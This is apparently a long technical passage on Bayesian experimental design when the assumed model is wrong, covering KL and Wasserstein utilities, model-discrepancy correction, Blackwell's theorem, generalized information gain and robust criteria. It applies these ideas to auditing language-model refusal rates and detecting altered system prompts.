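KL divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each value and ignores how far apart the values are. Wasserstein distance takes this into account. If one distribution is a pile of sand and the other is the shape the pile should have, Wasserstein distance measures how far the sand has to travel under the most efficient plan for moving it. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

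$$W_p(P, Q) = \left(\inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\gamma}\, \|a-b\|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where each $\gamma$ is a plan that pairs starting points $a$, distributed as $P$, with end points $b$, distributed as $Q$. With $p = 1$ this is the average distance travelled, and with $p = 2$ it is the root-mean-square distance. It stays finite even when the two distributions don't overlap, whereas KL divergence is then infinite. That could matter after a correction to the model, which may move the posterior to a region that the engineer had previously ruled out. Yang and colleagues mention this as a theoretical risk for KL divergence but never ran into it.

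The drawback is that Wasserstein distance depends on where the posterior ends up as well as on how much the engineer has learned. Yang and colleagues show this with a prior that is uniform between $-A$ and $A$. If a measurement leaves her certain that the answer is 0, the distance from prior to posterior is

$$W_2 = \frac{A}{\sqrt{3}}$$

If it leaves two equally likely answers, at $\mu - \Delta$ and $\mu + \Delta$, the distance is

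$$W_2 = \sqrt{\mu^2 + \Delta^2 - A\Delta + \tfrac{A^2}{3}}$$

Take $A = 1$. Certainty that the answer is 0 scores 0.58. Being torn between −0.1 and 0.1 scores less, 0.49, as it should. But being torn between 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.70, more than certainty at 0, because the probability from the far side of the range has to travel further. Yang and colleagues call this a *false reward*. KL divergence avoids it. (Strictly, it is infinite for exact points, but for narrow peaks of equal width, one peak always scores one bit more than two, wherever they are.)

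They found the same effect with a noise-free sensor in a square. The engineer learns from a reading only how far the source is from the sensor, so her posterior is a ring centred on the sensor, or a point if the sensor is exactly at the source. As they moved the sensor from the source towards a corner, the Wasserstein score fell, then began to rise about 40% of the way along. At about 70% it exceeded the score for a sensor at the source, even though the ring was large. Widening the range of the prior reduces the effect but requires more computation.

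### Which measure located the source faster

Yang and colleagues scored measurements in two ways. *Expected utility*, like EIG, averages the gain over the readings that the engineer's model predicts. *Actual utility* uses the reading that the real system would give at each candidate point. An engineer can rarely know that reading in advance, although cheap, imprecise probes might give her a rough idea of it. Actual utility is useful in a simulation because the choice of measurement then doesn't depend on the readings her model predicts.

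| Assumed strength (true value 2) | Utility | True position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Actual | (0.3, 0.4) | KL more certain after one measurement; little difference from the second |
| 2 | Expected | (0.3, 0.4) | Wasserstein needs one more measurement to become equally certain |
| 2 | Expected | (0.1, 0.1) | Wasserstein more certain throughout |
| 3 | Actual | (0.4, 0.4) | Wasserstein closer to the source by the second stage |
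| 3 | Expected | (0.3, 0.4) | Wasserstein posterior covers the source by stage 3, KL posterior by stage 4 |

With the right model and expected utility, the engineer took the first measurement at about (0.3, 0.3) under KL divergence and at about (0.2, 0.2) under Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance did better when the source was at (0.1, 0.1) because its measurement was closer to the source. About an eighth of the square is closer to (0.2, 0.2) than to (0.3, 0.3), so an engineer with no idea where the source is should expect KL divergence to do better about seven times out of eight.

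When the model had the wrong source strength, scoring by KL divergence gave a sharp posterior in the wrong place. Scoring by Wasserstein distance gave a broader one that left more probability near the source, and the engineer needed less contrary evidence to move it to the right position. Her estimate of the strength also reached the true value sooner with Wasserstein distance. The gap between the two measures was narrower under expected utility. Yang and colleagues explain that a measurement chosen for its average gain may not suit the real source well, which adds uncertainty with either measure.

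Part of the advantage may come simply from where the sensor stood. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is no current and that the plume is bell-shaped with width $w$. An engineer who assumes a strength of 3 will infer a distance $r'$ from the sensor to the source when the true distance is $r$, where

$$r'^2 = r^2 + 2w^2 \ln 1.5$$

Her estimate of the source's location is off by $0.9w$ if the sensor is at the source, but by only $0.19w$ if the sensor is $2w$ away. So the centre of the plume, which she chose under KL divergence and actual utility, is also where assuming the wrong strength causes the largest error. Under Wasserstein distance, she moved the sensor away from the centre because of the false reward. That criterion did not detect that the strength was wrong, and with a different error the same move might be harmful.

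The evidence is also limited. Each case in the table has a single true position, and Yang and colleagues say that exceptions under the wrong model were rare but don't report how many there were. They found the same pattern in a second problem, where an engineer locates a source of sound in a material. KL divergence gave the sharper posterior for every source position they show when she assumed the correct material properties. When she assumed the wrong ones, she needed three stages to find the source using KL divergence and two using Wasserstein distance.

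### Correcting the model and the estimate in turn

In all the runs with a wrong strength, the engineer also corrected her model as she went. At each stage she followed the same procedure:

1. Using her current value for the strength, she picks the measurement with the highest expected gain about the position, takes it and updates her posterior.
2. She finds the most probable position and treats it as correct for the moment.
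3. Given that position, she picks a second measurement with the highest expected gain about the strength, and takes it.
4. She adjusts the strength until the model fits the second measurement as well as possible.
5. She returns to her original prior, uniform over the square, and re-analyses every position measurement so far using the corrected strength. The result is her prior for the next stage.

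In ordinary Bayesian updating she would skip the last step and carry her posterior forward. That works if the model is right, but otherwise her posterior still reflects every early measurement as she interpreted it using the wrong model, even after she corrects the strength. Re-analysis fixes this and takes only computing time. She can repeat the correction and re-analysis several times on the same data, though Yang and colleagues warn that the answer she settles on may not be the best one.

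Alternating between estimating the position and correcting the strength mainly saves computation. If only the strength were in doubt, an engineer could instead apply Bayes' rule to the position and strength together, three numbers in all. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* did this as a benchmark and found both the position and the strength within five stages. Alternating gave similar results with less computation, and the saving matters more when the correction has dozens of parameters.

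The engineer corrects the strength as if the position were right, and then the position as if the strength were right, so a poor guess at one delays correction of the other. This is part of why KL divergence was slower under the wrong model. In some problems the procedure would never reach the truth. With the simple machine, for example, a flexible correction can make up for a wrong efficiency, so her predictions would improve while the efficiency stayed wrong. The plume problem is easier because position and strength affect the pattern of readings in different ways, and the engineer knows the equation that relates them.

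### When the form of the model is wrong

*Active Learning of Model Discrepancy* also tested an error that was harder to correct. The engineer's formula had the source fading much more slowly with distance than it really did, and she corrected the formula with a neural network of 37 parameters. Her posterior did not cover the source's true position without this correction. With the network, the posterior moved towards the true position over the first three stages and then drifted away again.

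The drift came from the third measurement. Each stage used a single measurement both to locate the source and to train the network, and the third was informative about the position but not about the network. The error in the predicted concentrations, calculated as the total absolute error divided by the total true concentration, was 1.55 with the untrained network, 0.67 after training on the third measurement, and 0.30 after training on a better-placed one. The third measurement more than halved the error across the square but moved the estimated position away from the true one.

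Yang, Dong and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration*, an earlier paper with the same main title as their comparison of the two measures, therefore gave the correction a measurement of its own. To choose it, they needed the expected gain about all 37 parameters, which is too expensive to calculate by ordinary Bayesian methods. They used *ensemble Kalman inversion*, a technique related to methods in weather forecasting. It starts with a few dozen random guesses $\theta^{(j)}$ at the parameters and simulates the reading $g^{(j)}$ that each would produce. It then moves every guess towards values that fit the observed (or hypothetical) reading $y$:

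$$\theta^{(j)}_{\text{new}} = \theta^{(j)} + C_{\theta g}\,(C_{gg} + \Gamma)^{-1}\,\big(y^{(j)} - g^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $C_{\theta g}$ is the covariance between the guesses and their simulated readings, $C_{gg}$ is the covariance of the simulated readings, $\Gamma$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $y^{(j)}$ is $y$ plus a random draw of that noise. Treating the old and new sets of guesses as samples from normal distributions gives an approximate KL divergence between them.

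Suppose the guesses at a source's strength have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and the reading equals the strength plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The multiplier in the formula is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. A reading of 2 moves the mean from 3 to 2.2 and cuts the variance to 0.2. Together, these changes give an information gain of about 1.05 bits. The engineer scores a possible measurement by averaging such gains over simulated readings. This requires only how the reading and each parameter vary together across the guesses, so the engineer doesn't need to work out how the reading changes with each parameter.

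With measurements chosen this way, the posterior converged on the true position. But the correction was reliable only near the places where the engineer measured. The table gives the error in the predicted concentrations before and after each correction, both near that stage's position measurement and across the whole square.

| Stage | Nearby, before | Nearby, after | Whole square, before | Whole square, after |
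| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The error near the measurements fell at every stage, while the error across the whole square rose in three of the five stages. The engineer still located the source because she used the model's predictions only at the points where she measured. Anyone who used the model to estimate the concentration elsewhere would have got badly wrong answers, even though it had passed its latest check.

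Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, reduced the computation needed to choose measurements for the correction. Their method uses one set of guesses for similar simulated readings instead of a new set for each. For the 37-parameter network, this cut the number of plume simulations from 600,000 to 25,000. When they picked these measurements at random, the posterior failed to concentrate on the source. That isn't evidence against using random tests to find unsuspected faults, because this engineer already knew which part of her model was wrong and had only a few measurements with which to fix it.

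Always testing at the current best answer can stall the search, as Madhavan, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders (2026) explain in *Hyper-Differential Sensitivity Analysis with Respect to Model Discrepancy*. They correct a fast but less accurate simulation with a few runs of an accurate one. If the two happen to agree at the first best answer, the correction leaves that answer unchanged and the rule picks the same run again, however much the simulations differ elsewhere. They instead choose the run that most reduces uncertainty about the discrepancy in a neighbourhood of the best answer, and they make the neighbourhood larger when the last update moved that answer further.

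They applied this to a contaminant that heats the fluid and so changes the current, an effect the less accurate simulation leaves out. With at most five runs of the accurate simulation, they reduced the quantity they were minimizing, mainly the mismatch with the observed concentrations, by a factor of about 100. In a simpler problem, two runs chosen one after the other gave a better answer than six chosen all at once.

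### What an evaluator of language models can reuse

Sensor positions are much easier to search over than prompts. A position is two numbers, and a small move usually changes the reading only a little, so a program can improve a measurement in small steps. The engineers can also use the plume equation to predict readings at other points from a reading at one. A prompt has no such coordinates. Changing one word can turn a refusal into compliance, and no known equation predicts the response to one prompt from the response to another. The engineers' search methods therefore apply directly only where the evaluator varies a number, such as the length of a prompt or the sampling temperature.

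Another difficulty with Wasserstein distance is that the evaluator has to decide how far apart two values of the unknown are. If she measures refusal rates in percentage points, going from 50% to 60% is a bigger change than going from 99% to 99.9%. If she uses log-odds, the second change is more than five times as big as the first. Her choice of scale could change which test scores highest, whereas KL divergence is the same on both scales. Unknowns such as whether somebody has changed the system prompt or the numerical precision have no natural distance between their values.

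Testing the doubtful part of the assumed model separately and re-analysing old data are two parts of the procedure that need neither smooth settings nor known physics. Suppose an evaluator assumes that her judge never makes mistakes. It labels 900 of 1,000 responses as refusals, so she estimates a refusal rate of 90%, five points below the documented 95%. She then has people label a sample of the responses, chosen to measure the judge's errors, and finds that it mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of non-refusals. Re-analysing the original verdicts with these error rates gives (0.90 − 0.05)/0.90, or 94.4%, which is within a three-point tolerance of the documented rate.

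If she had kept her old posterior and applied the correction only to new verdicts, another 1,000 verdicts would have brought her estimate to just 92%. She can avoid this only if she kept the individual verdicts. Keeping the full responses as well would let her check them for errors that don't show up in a refused-or-complied label. Human labels also avoid the weakness of correcting in turn, because they measure the judge's errors without assuming anything about the true refusal rate.

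For the engineer, the source's strength was a nuisance parameter, so changing it from 3 to 2 corrected the model. If a manufacturer had documented the strength as 3, the same change would have been a finding that the system departed from its documentation. An evaluator can revise her account of the judge or add to her list of alternatives, but she should leave the documented model $M_0$ as it is. If she added a flexible correction to $M_0$ and fitted it to the responses, the corrected model would match the deployed system whether or not the documentation did.

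Re-analysis also assumes that the old data describe the same system as the new data. The physics of the plume stayed the same between measurements, but a provider can change a deployed system at any time, and the evaluator is testing for such changes. She should record when she collected each response and resend some of the old prompts before pooling the results.

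## When a more informative test makes conclusions worse

An evaluator can pay people to check a language model's verdicts, which makes her test more accurate. The statistician David Blackwell proved that a more accurate test can't leave her worse off, provided she updates her beliefs correctly and then takes the best action given those beliefs. But a more accurate test can do harm if her assumed model is wrong or if somebody else acts on her results by a fixed rule.

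### Blackwell's theorem

One experiment is more informative than another in the *Blackwell order* if a tester could reproduce the second by adding noise to the results of the first, without knowing which hypothesis is true. A judge that misreads 5% of responses adds such noise, so reading the responses correctly is more informative than reading the judge's verdicts. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) gives an equivalent definition, in which every decision maker likes the first experiment at least as well as the second, whatever she has to decide. The first definition implies the second because a tester with the clean results can always add the noise herself and do whatever she would have done with the noisy ones, so the clean results are at least as useful to her.

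*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) notes that with only two hypotheses, the order depends only on false alarms and missed detections. One test is more informative than another if it misses no more alterations at any given false-alarm rate. Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way, including the earlier prompts A and B. The altered system complies with A half the time and never refuses B, while the documented system never complies with A and refuses B half the time. With A, the evaluator can catch half of all alterations without any false alarms, and she can't do this with B. With B, she can catch every alteration if she accepts a false-alarm rate of 50%. At that rate A would catch only 75%, because she would have to raise the alarm after every compliance and half the refusals.

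Expected information gain (EIG) respects the Blackwell order because noise averages posteriors together. In the refusal example, compliance raises the evaluator's probability for an altered system prompt from 10% to 36%, and a refusal lowers it to 8%. When the judge reports compliance, there is a 59% chance that the system really complied and a 41% chance that the judge misread a refusal, so the evaluator's posterior is the weighted average, 24%. The KL divergence from the prior is a *convex* function of the posterior, so its value at an average of posteriors is never higher than the average of its values at those posteriors. Averaging posteriors therefore can't raise the EIG, and here it lowers the EIG from 0.027 to 0.016 bits.

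Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, sets out the general result that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when it gives at least as high an expected value for every convex function of the posterior. Ginebra also proposes that any measure of an experiment's information must at least be a real number, equal zero when the experiment's results don't depend on the unknown, and respect the Blackwell order, so no valid measure can be negative.

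### What happens when the updating is wrong

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that a signal can leave a decision maker worse off if she doesn't follow Bayes' rule. In one example, she thinks two states are equally likely. She can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or act, which gains 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad one, so acting is worthwhile only if the good state is more than 60% likely. A weak signal should raise her probability of the good state to 56% and leave her doing nothing. If she overreacts and raises it to 62.5%, she acts and loses 1.9 on average each time, whereas she would have lost nothing without the signal.

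Underreaction does less damage. Suppose she moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. With a signal that should take her to either 0 or 75%, her average payoff is 5.0. A more detailed signal splits the 75% into 62.5% and 87.5%. She should act in both cases, but the 62.5% signal moves her only to 56%, so she does nothing when she receives it, and her average payoff falls to 4.6. If she underreacts, information never leaves her worse off than having none, but a more detailed signal can leave her worse off than a less detailed one.

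Whitmeyer considers every updating rule that applies the same distortion, or none, to the correct posterior whatever the experiment. Of these, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never hurts and that it always helps with some decision. A decision maker who uses another rule may not notice when information harms her decisions. Judged by her own distorted beliefs, any information is at least as good as none, because she changes her action only when the new one looks better to her. An evaluator who computes EIG from a wrong assumed model judges her tests in much the same way.

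### Expected generalized information gain

To measure the harm, somebody has to judge the evaluator's conclusions from outside her assumed model. Duersch and Catanach (2019) derived a theory in which information is a change in belief, and Catanach and Das use a measure from it that involves three distributions: the beliefs before a test, the beliefs after it, and a third distribution from whose standpoint the change counts as a gain or a loss. Their *expected generalized information gain*, or EGIG, takes the standpoint of the true model:

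$$\mathrm{EGIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*(\theta, y \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, x)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the evaluator's assumed model and $p^*$ is the true one. She still updates with $p$, but the average runs over the unknowns and responses that really occur. If $p$ and $p^*$ are the same, EGIG equals EIG. If her prior is right but her likelihood is wrong, EGIG splits into two parts:

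$$\mathrm{EGIG}(x) = \mathrm{EIG}^*(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p^*(y \mid x)}\, D\big(p^*(\theta \mid y, x)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid y, x)\big)$$

The first part is how much an analyst with the true model would expect to learn. The second is the average divergence from the correct posterior to the evaluator's. EGIG is negative when the second part is larger. Unlike expected discriminatory information, which compares predicted responses, EGIG compares beliefs about $\theta$, so both models must contain the same unknown.

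For example, let $\theta$ be the average quality of a system's answers, on a scale where the evaluator's prior is a standard normal distribution. She has a language model grade the answers and assumes that each grade equals $\theta$ plus independent noise with variance 1. The average of $n$ grades then has noise variance $r = 1/n$. In fact the grader scores everything $b = 0.5$ too high, and she hasn't noticed. Catanach and Das's formula for a single measurement gives, in nats,

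$$\mathrm{EGIG} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{1+r}{r} - \frac{b^2}{r(1+r)}\right]$$

The logarithm alone, halved, is the EIG, which a constant bias doesn't change.

| Grades averaged | Noise variance $r$ | EIG | EGIG | Typical error of her estimate | 95% intervals that contain $\theta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 88% |
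| 10 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.31 | −10.07 | 0.50 | 0.1% |

The average of 100 grades is more informative in Blackwell's sense than the average of 10, because she could reproduce the 10-grade average by adding noise to the 100-grade one. Yet the EGIG falls from 0.06 with 10 grades to −10.07 with 100. It is highest with three grades and negative with eleven or more. With 100 grades, her posterior is centred about five of its own standard deviations from where it should be.

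Her best guess, however, keeps improving. Its typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 0.75 with one grade to 0.50 with 100, because the noise shrinks and the bias stays about the same. If she published only that guess, more grades would still help a little. They do harm by making her overconfident. She reports narrow intervals that almost never contain the true value, and the logarithm in EGIG penalizes this very heavily. Whether a more precise test makes her worse off therefore depends on whether anyone relies on her stated uncertainty.

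### New axioms for information

EGIG assigns zero to an uninformative experiment, as Ginebra requires, but it can be negative and doesn't respect the Blackwell order, as in the biased grader example. Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, treat this as a problem with the old axioms. They show that Blackwell monotonicity and other commonly accepted axioms fail when the model, or the approximation used to compute the posterior, is wrong. The designs ranked most informative can then amplify a bias and lead to confident but incorrect conclusions.

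Callahan and Catanach replace the old axioms with a generalized set and prove that EGIG, which penalizes inferential error, satisfies it. They also derive a second measure that penalizes model error. In the grader example, the inferential error is the shift in the evaluator's posterior, and the model error is the bias that her model leaves out. Their framework gave reliable guidance in demonstrations on common kinds of misspecification where the classical methods failed.

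Under the old axioms, no valid measure can be negative, so none can show that a test left somebody worse off than before. That is a reason to change them, though changing axioms to fit a measure may look like special pleading. A similar limit appears in work on forecasts. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares two sets of predictions by the largest payoff advantage, suitably scaled, that one offers over the other in any decision. The comparison reduces to Blackwell's order when both predictors are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. An evaluator whose 95% intervals contain the truth one time in a thousand is far from calibrated.

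### The true model is unknown

EGIG requires the true model, but an evaluator who had that model would use it to analyse her results and would not need EGIG. Catanach and Das reply that an evaluator without the true model can either list plausible models that she wants her design to be robust to, or calculate how sensitive EGIG is to small changes in the model she has.

The set of plausible models needn't be very detailed. In the grader example, only the square of the bias enters the formula, so the evaluator needs a rough idea of the bias's size but not its direction. If she thinks the bias is typically about 0.5, EGIG is highest at three grades. For a typical bias of 0.2 it is highest at 24 grades, and for 0.1 at 99. She could average EGIG over the set, as here, or use the worst case, as minimax criteria do.

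But if she can describe a bias, she can include it in her assumed model. Suppose she treats it as an unknown with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. With 100 grades, her EGIG is then 0.79 nats, nearly twice what she could get by stopping at three, and further grades no longer hurt. Correcting the analysis is therefore better than collecting less data. EGIG is most useful for choosing tests when she can't correct the analysis, perhaps because the better model takes too much computation or another organization has chosen the method. EGIG doesn't protect her against an error missing from her list of plausible models.

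Catanach and Das simulated an F-16 fighter aircraft using equations for its pitch, speed and angle of attack. They added one sensor, which reads a weighted mixture of the pitch angle, the angle of attack and the rate of pitch, and treated the weights as the design. Each coefficient in the aircraft's real dynamics differs from its assumed value by an unknown proportion. For each choice of weights, they calculated the EIG and the gradient of EGIG with respect to these errors, which measures how sensitive EGIG is to small changes in them.

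The sensitivity varied by a factor of about four across designs, while the EIG varied much less. An engineer could therefore give up a little EIG for a sensor whose performance depends far less on the dynamics being exactly right. The simulation is simplified and linear, and Catanach and Das call the form of the sensor arbitrary.

A first derivative can also miss the kind of harm the biased grader does. The divergence between the correct posterior and the evaluator's grows with the square of a small error, so its slope is zero at zero error. The gradient in the F-16 study therefore reflects how much the information available to a correct analyst would change, but gives little indication of how badly a wrong analyst would be misled. In the grader example, the first derivative of EGIG with respect to the bias is zero at zero bias for any number of grades. The second derivative does show the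 harm, since it is −0.5 for one grade and −99 for 100. An evaluator who takes this approach should calculate both derivatives.

### When somebody else acts on the results

Even an evaluator with a perfect model can be worse off with more information if she doesn't make the final decision. Iqbal and Rainforth study experimenters whose data go to an external decision maker with a fixed rule, such as a significance test, that the experimenter can't change. They judge a design by its *usage risk*, the loss that the experimenter should expect when that rule picks the action. The usage risk is the sum of two terms:

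$$\text{usage risk} = \text{Bayes risk} + \text{incompatibility cost}$$

The *Bayes risk* is the loss she would expect if she chose the best action herself, and the *incompatibility cost* is the extra loss from having the rule choose instead. If the action is to publish probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, the incompatibility cost is the average KL divergence from her posterior to the published one. This has the same form as the penalty in EGIG. Iqbal and Rainforth therefore describe the failure that Callahan and Catanach found as a special case, in which the fixed rule is the experimenter's own faulty inference.

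One of their simulations is a drug trial in which the therapy may help all patients or only a subgroup, and the regulator applies a test it announced beforehand. If the company designs a one-stage trial as though the regulator would take the best action given the company's own beliefs and interests, its best plan is to run no trial, which is worth nothing under the regulator's actual test. The best one-stage trial designed for that test is worth about €52 million, and one that adapts halfway through is worth about €58 million.

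In another simulation, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods divided into 16 zones, destroying some units each time. The consumer suspects four of the zones and accepts the batch only if at least 80% sure that it is good. Iqbal and Rainforth trained one inspection policy on the consumer's rule and another on the manufacturer's own beliefs. The policy trained on the consumer's rule made 96% of its first five inspections in the suspected zones, compared with 15% for the other policy. The policy trained on the manufacturer's beliefs also tended to stop as soon as the manufacturer's decision was settled, which left the consumer accepting fewer than 1% of the batches. Its average loss was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for random inspection and 0.27 for the policy trained on the consumer's rule.

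Iqbal and Rainforth also prove when more information is guaranteed not to hurt, for rules that depend on the data only through the experimenter's posterior and for a finite number of hypotheses. This holds if and only if the rule's *posterior risk*, the expected loss from the action it picks at a given posterior, is a *concave* function. Concavity means that splitting one belief into several more extreme ones never raises the average loss. A rule that picks the best action for each belief always has a concave risk, which is Blackwell's theorem again, but other rules may not.

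### A regulator with a pass-fail threshold

Iqbal and Rainforth don't discuss audits of AI systems, and the following application is the author's own. An evaluator reports to a regulator the probability that somebody has altered a system's prompt. The regulator suspends the system if the probability is above 30% and passes it otherwise. The evaluator thinks suspending an unaltered system and passing an altered one are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each, so she would suspend only above 50%. Her prior is 10%, and the refusal rates are again 95% and 75%.

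With no test, the regulator passes the system and her expected loss is 0.100. If she sends one prompt and reads the response correctly, her expected loss rises to 0.120. When the system complies, which happens 7% of the time, the probability that it was altered rises to 36% and the regulator suspends it, but in most of those cases it is unaltered. If she relies on the error-prone judge instead, the probability never exceeds 24% and the regulator always passes the system. Her expected loss then stays at 0.100, so the noisier test is better for her.

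The risk jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at the regulator's threshold, so it isn't concave. The risk is the probability of an alteration below the threshold and the probability that the suspended system is fine above it. If the threshold were 50%, the risk would rise smoothly to 0.5 and then fall, and no test could make matters worse. A threshold of 80% would resemble underreaction, in that a test would never be worse than none, but a more informative test could be worse than a less informative one.

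The harm is limited to very small tests. The expected loss falls from 0.144 with two prompts to 0.091 with three and 0.037 with twenty. The evaluator would do better to agree with the regulator beforehand on a minimum number of queries, or on a threshold that reflects how serious each of the two mistakes is. Adding noise on purpose, or keeping a result from the regulator, would be a bad way to deal with the problem.

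Uncertainty about the rule can also help. Iqbal and Rainforth show that the average risk over several rules can be concave even if no individual rule's risk is, provided that the rule is chosen independently of the system's state. Suppose the evaluator publishes her result and readers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If $q$ is her probability of an alteration, the average risk is $2q(1-q)$, which is concave. More information then doesn't hurt on average, though it may still lead some readers to worse decisions.

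The calculation has two weaknesses in an audit. Usage risk is an expectation under the experimenter's beliefs, so an evaluator who has the refusal rates wrong will plan for the wrong posteriors. The calculation also works with any loss the experimenter supplies, so a developer that tests its own system and counts a loss only when the regulator suspends that system could use the method to pick the prompts most likely to earn a pass. That gives the regulator a reason to choose some of the prompts itself.

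## Criteria built to tolerate a wrong model

To calculate EGIG, an evaluator needs the true model or a set of stand-ins for it. Three other criteria need neither, and each changes expected information gain (EIG) so that errors in the assumed model do less damage. They were designed for experimenters who want good estimates from an imperfect model, whereas an evaluator of documentation wants to find out whether a model is wrong.

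### Robust EIG and the least favourable prior

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) guards against a wrong prior. In its opening example, a doctor has two blood tests for a condition. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive half the time. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time in each direction. If the doctor thinks the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an EIG of 0.31 bits. If the right figure is 40% or 60%, B's EIG is 0.30 bits either way, while A's is 0.28 at 40% and 0.32 at 60%. A cautious doctor would choose B, because its EIG depends less on the prior.

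To generalize this, Go and Isaac consider every prior $q$ whose KL divergence from the stated prior $p$ is at most some radius $\epsilon$, and value a test by its lowest EIG over that set. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they approximate it. Let $d_\theta(x)$ be the KL divergence from the responses that hypothesis $\theta$ predicts to the average prediction under the stated prior. Ordinary EIG is the average of $d_\theta(x)$ over the prior, and robust EIG is the lowest average that any prior in the set can give. It is never below the true worst case and exceeds it by at most $\epsilon$. In nats, it equals

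$$\mathrm{REIG}_\epsilon(x) = \max_{\lambda > 0}\left\{-\lambda\epsilon - \lambda \ln \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, e^{-d_\theta(x)/\lambda}\right\}$$

With this "log-sum-exp" formula, the criterion takes little computation. A program that estimates EIG by simulation can draw hypotheses from the prior and estimate $d_\theta(x)$ for each one. Averaging these values gives ordinary EIG. For robust EIG, the program uses the same values to search for the best value of a single number, $\lambda$, which in effect gives more weight to the hypotheses under which the test would yield the least information. With a small radius the result is close to the ordinary average, and with a large one it approaches the smallest $d_\theta(x)$ in the sample.

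In a simulated study of consumer preferences, Go and Isaac set the radius at 0.2 nats, the distance between the stated prior and a second prior. Robust EIG was lower than the EIG under either prior for every design, and the design with the highest robust EIG was not the one with the highest ordinary EIG. They also used the formula to correct estimates based on too few simulations. In a problem of dividing participants between two groups, a radius of 0.1 lowered the estimates that were much too high and left the accurate ones alone. In two other problems, the same radius overcorrected. Go and Isaac do not settle how to choose the radius, and they doubt that it can usually be fixed in advance.

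If the stated prior is right, a robust criterion may lead the experimenter to pass over the test with the highest EIG. It can also undervalue tests for departures when the evaluator mostly trusts the documentation. In the refusal example, she gives an altered system prompt a probability of 10%, and 84% of the EIG of 0.027 bits comes from that hypothesis. The least favourable prior therefore makes an alteration even less probable. With a radius of 0.05 bits, the probability falls to about 3% and the robust EIG to 0.012 bits. At 0.152 bits, the set includes the prior under which an alteration is impossible, so the true worst-case EIG of every test for an alteration is zero.

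Go and Isaac also treat each hypothesis's predictions as certain, and a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero has probability zero throughout the set. Their criterion protects against assigning the wrong prior probabilities to the listed hypotheses, but not against leaving the true hypothesis off the list.

### Maximin design as a game against nature

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* allows the predictions to be wrong as well. It describes a game between an experimenter and an adversary called nature. The experimenter picks a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each test. Nature sees the policy, but not the test drawn from it, and picks the joint distribution of the unknown and the responses to minimize what the experimenter learns. Without a limit, nature would make the responses independent of the unknown, and no test would be informative. The average KL divergence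 from nature's distribution to the assumed model's therefore can't exceed a limit $\rho$. Because this limit applies to the average over tests, nature can depart further from the assumed model on the more informative ones.

The solution replaces EIG with *Sibson's α-mutual information*, a measure that Robin Sibson introduced in 1969:

$$I_\alpha(x) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\log_2 \sum_y \left[\sum_\theta p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, x)^\alpha\right]^{1/\alpha}$$

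Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. As it approaches 1 the formula gives ordinary EIG, and as it approaches 0 the value of every test goes to zero. The experimenter should also update her beliefs differently, using the *tilted posterior*

$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid y, x) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, x)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, two responses shift her odds as much as one would under Bayes' rule.

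The budget and $\alpha$ are linked through a penalty $\beta$ on each bit of nature's divergence, with $\alpha = \beta/(1+\beta)$. The penalty is set so that nature's divergence equals the budget, so a larger budget means a smaller $\alpha$. The sharp benchmark item illustrates this. A strong system answers it correctly with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1, and the two systems are assumed to be equally likely.

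| $\alpha$ | Budget spent (bits) | Nature's chance of a correct answer, strong and weak | Worst-case gain (bits) | Sibson's measure (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.322 |
| 0.2 | 0.428 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.034 | 0.141 |

Sibson's measure is higher than the worst-case gain because it includes the penalty for distorting the model. If the distortion can be as large as 0.737 bits, then in the worst case both systems are right half the time and the item provides no information. The $\alpha$ that corresponds to a given limit on distortion depends on the tests, so an $\alpha$ of 0.5 doesn't represent the same amount of error for all tests.

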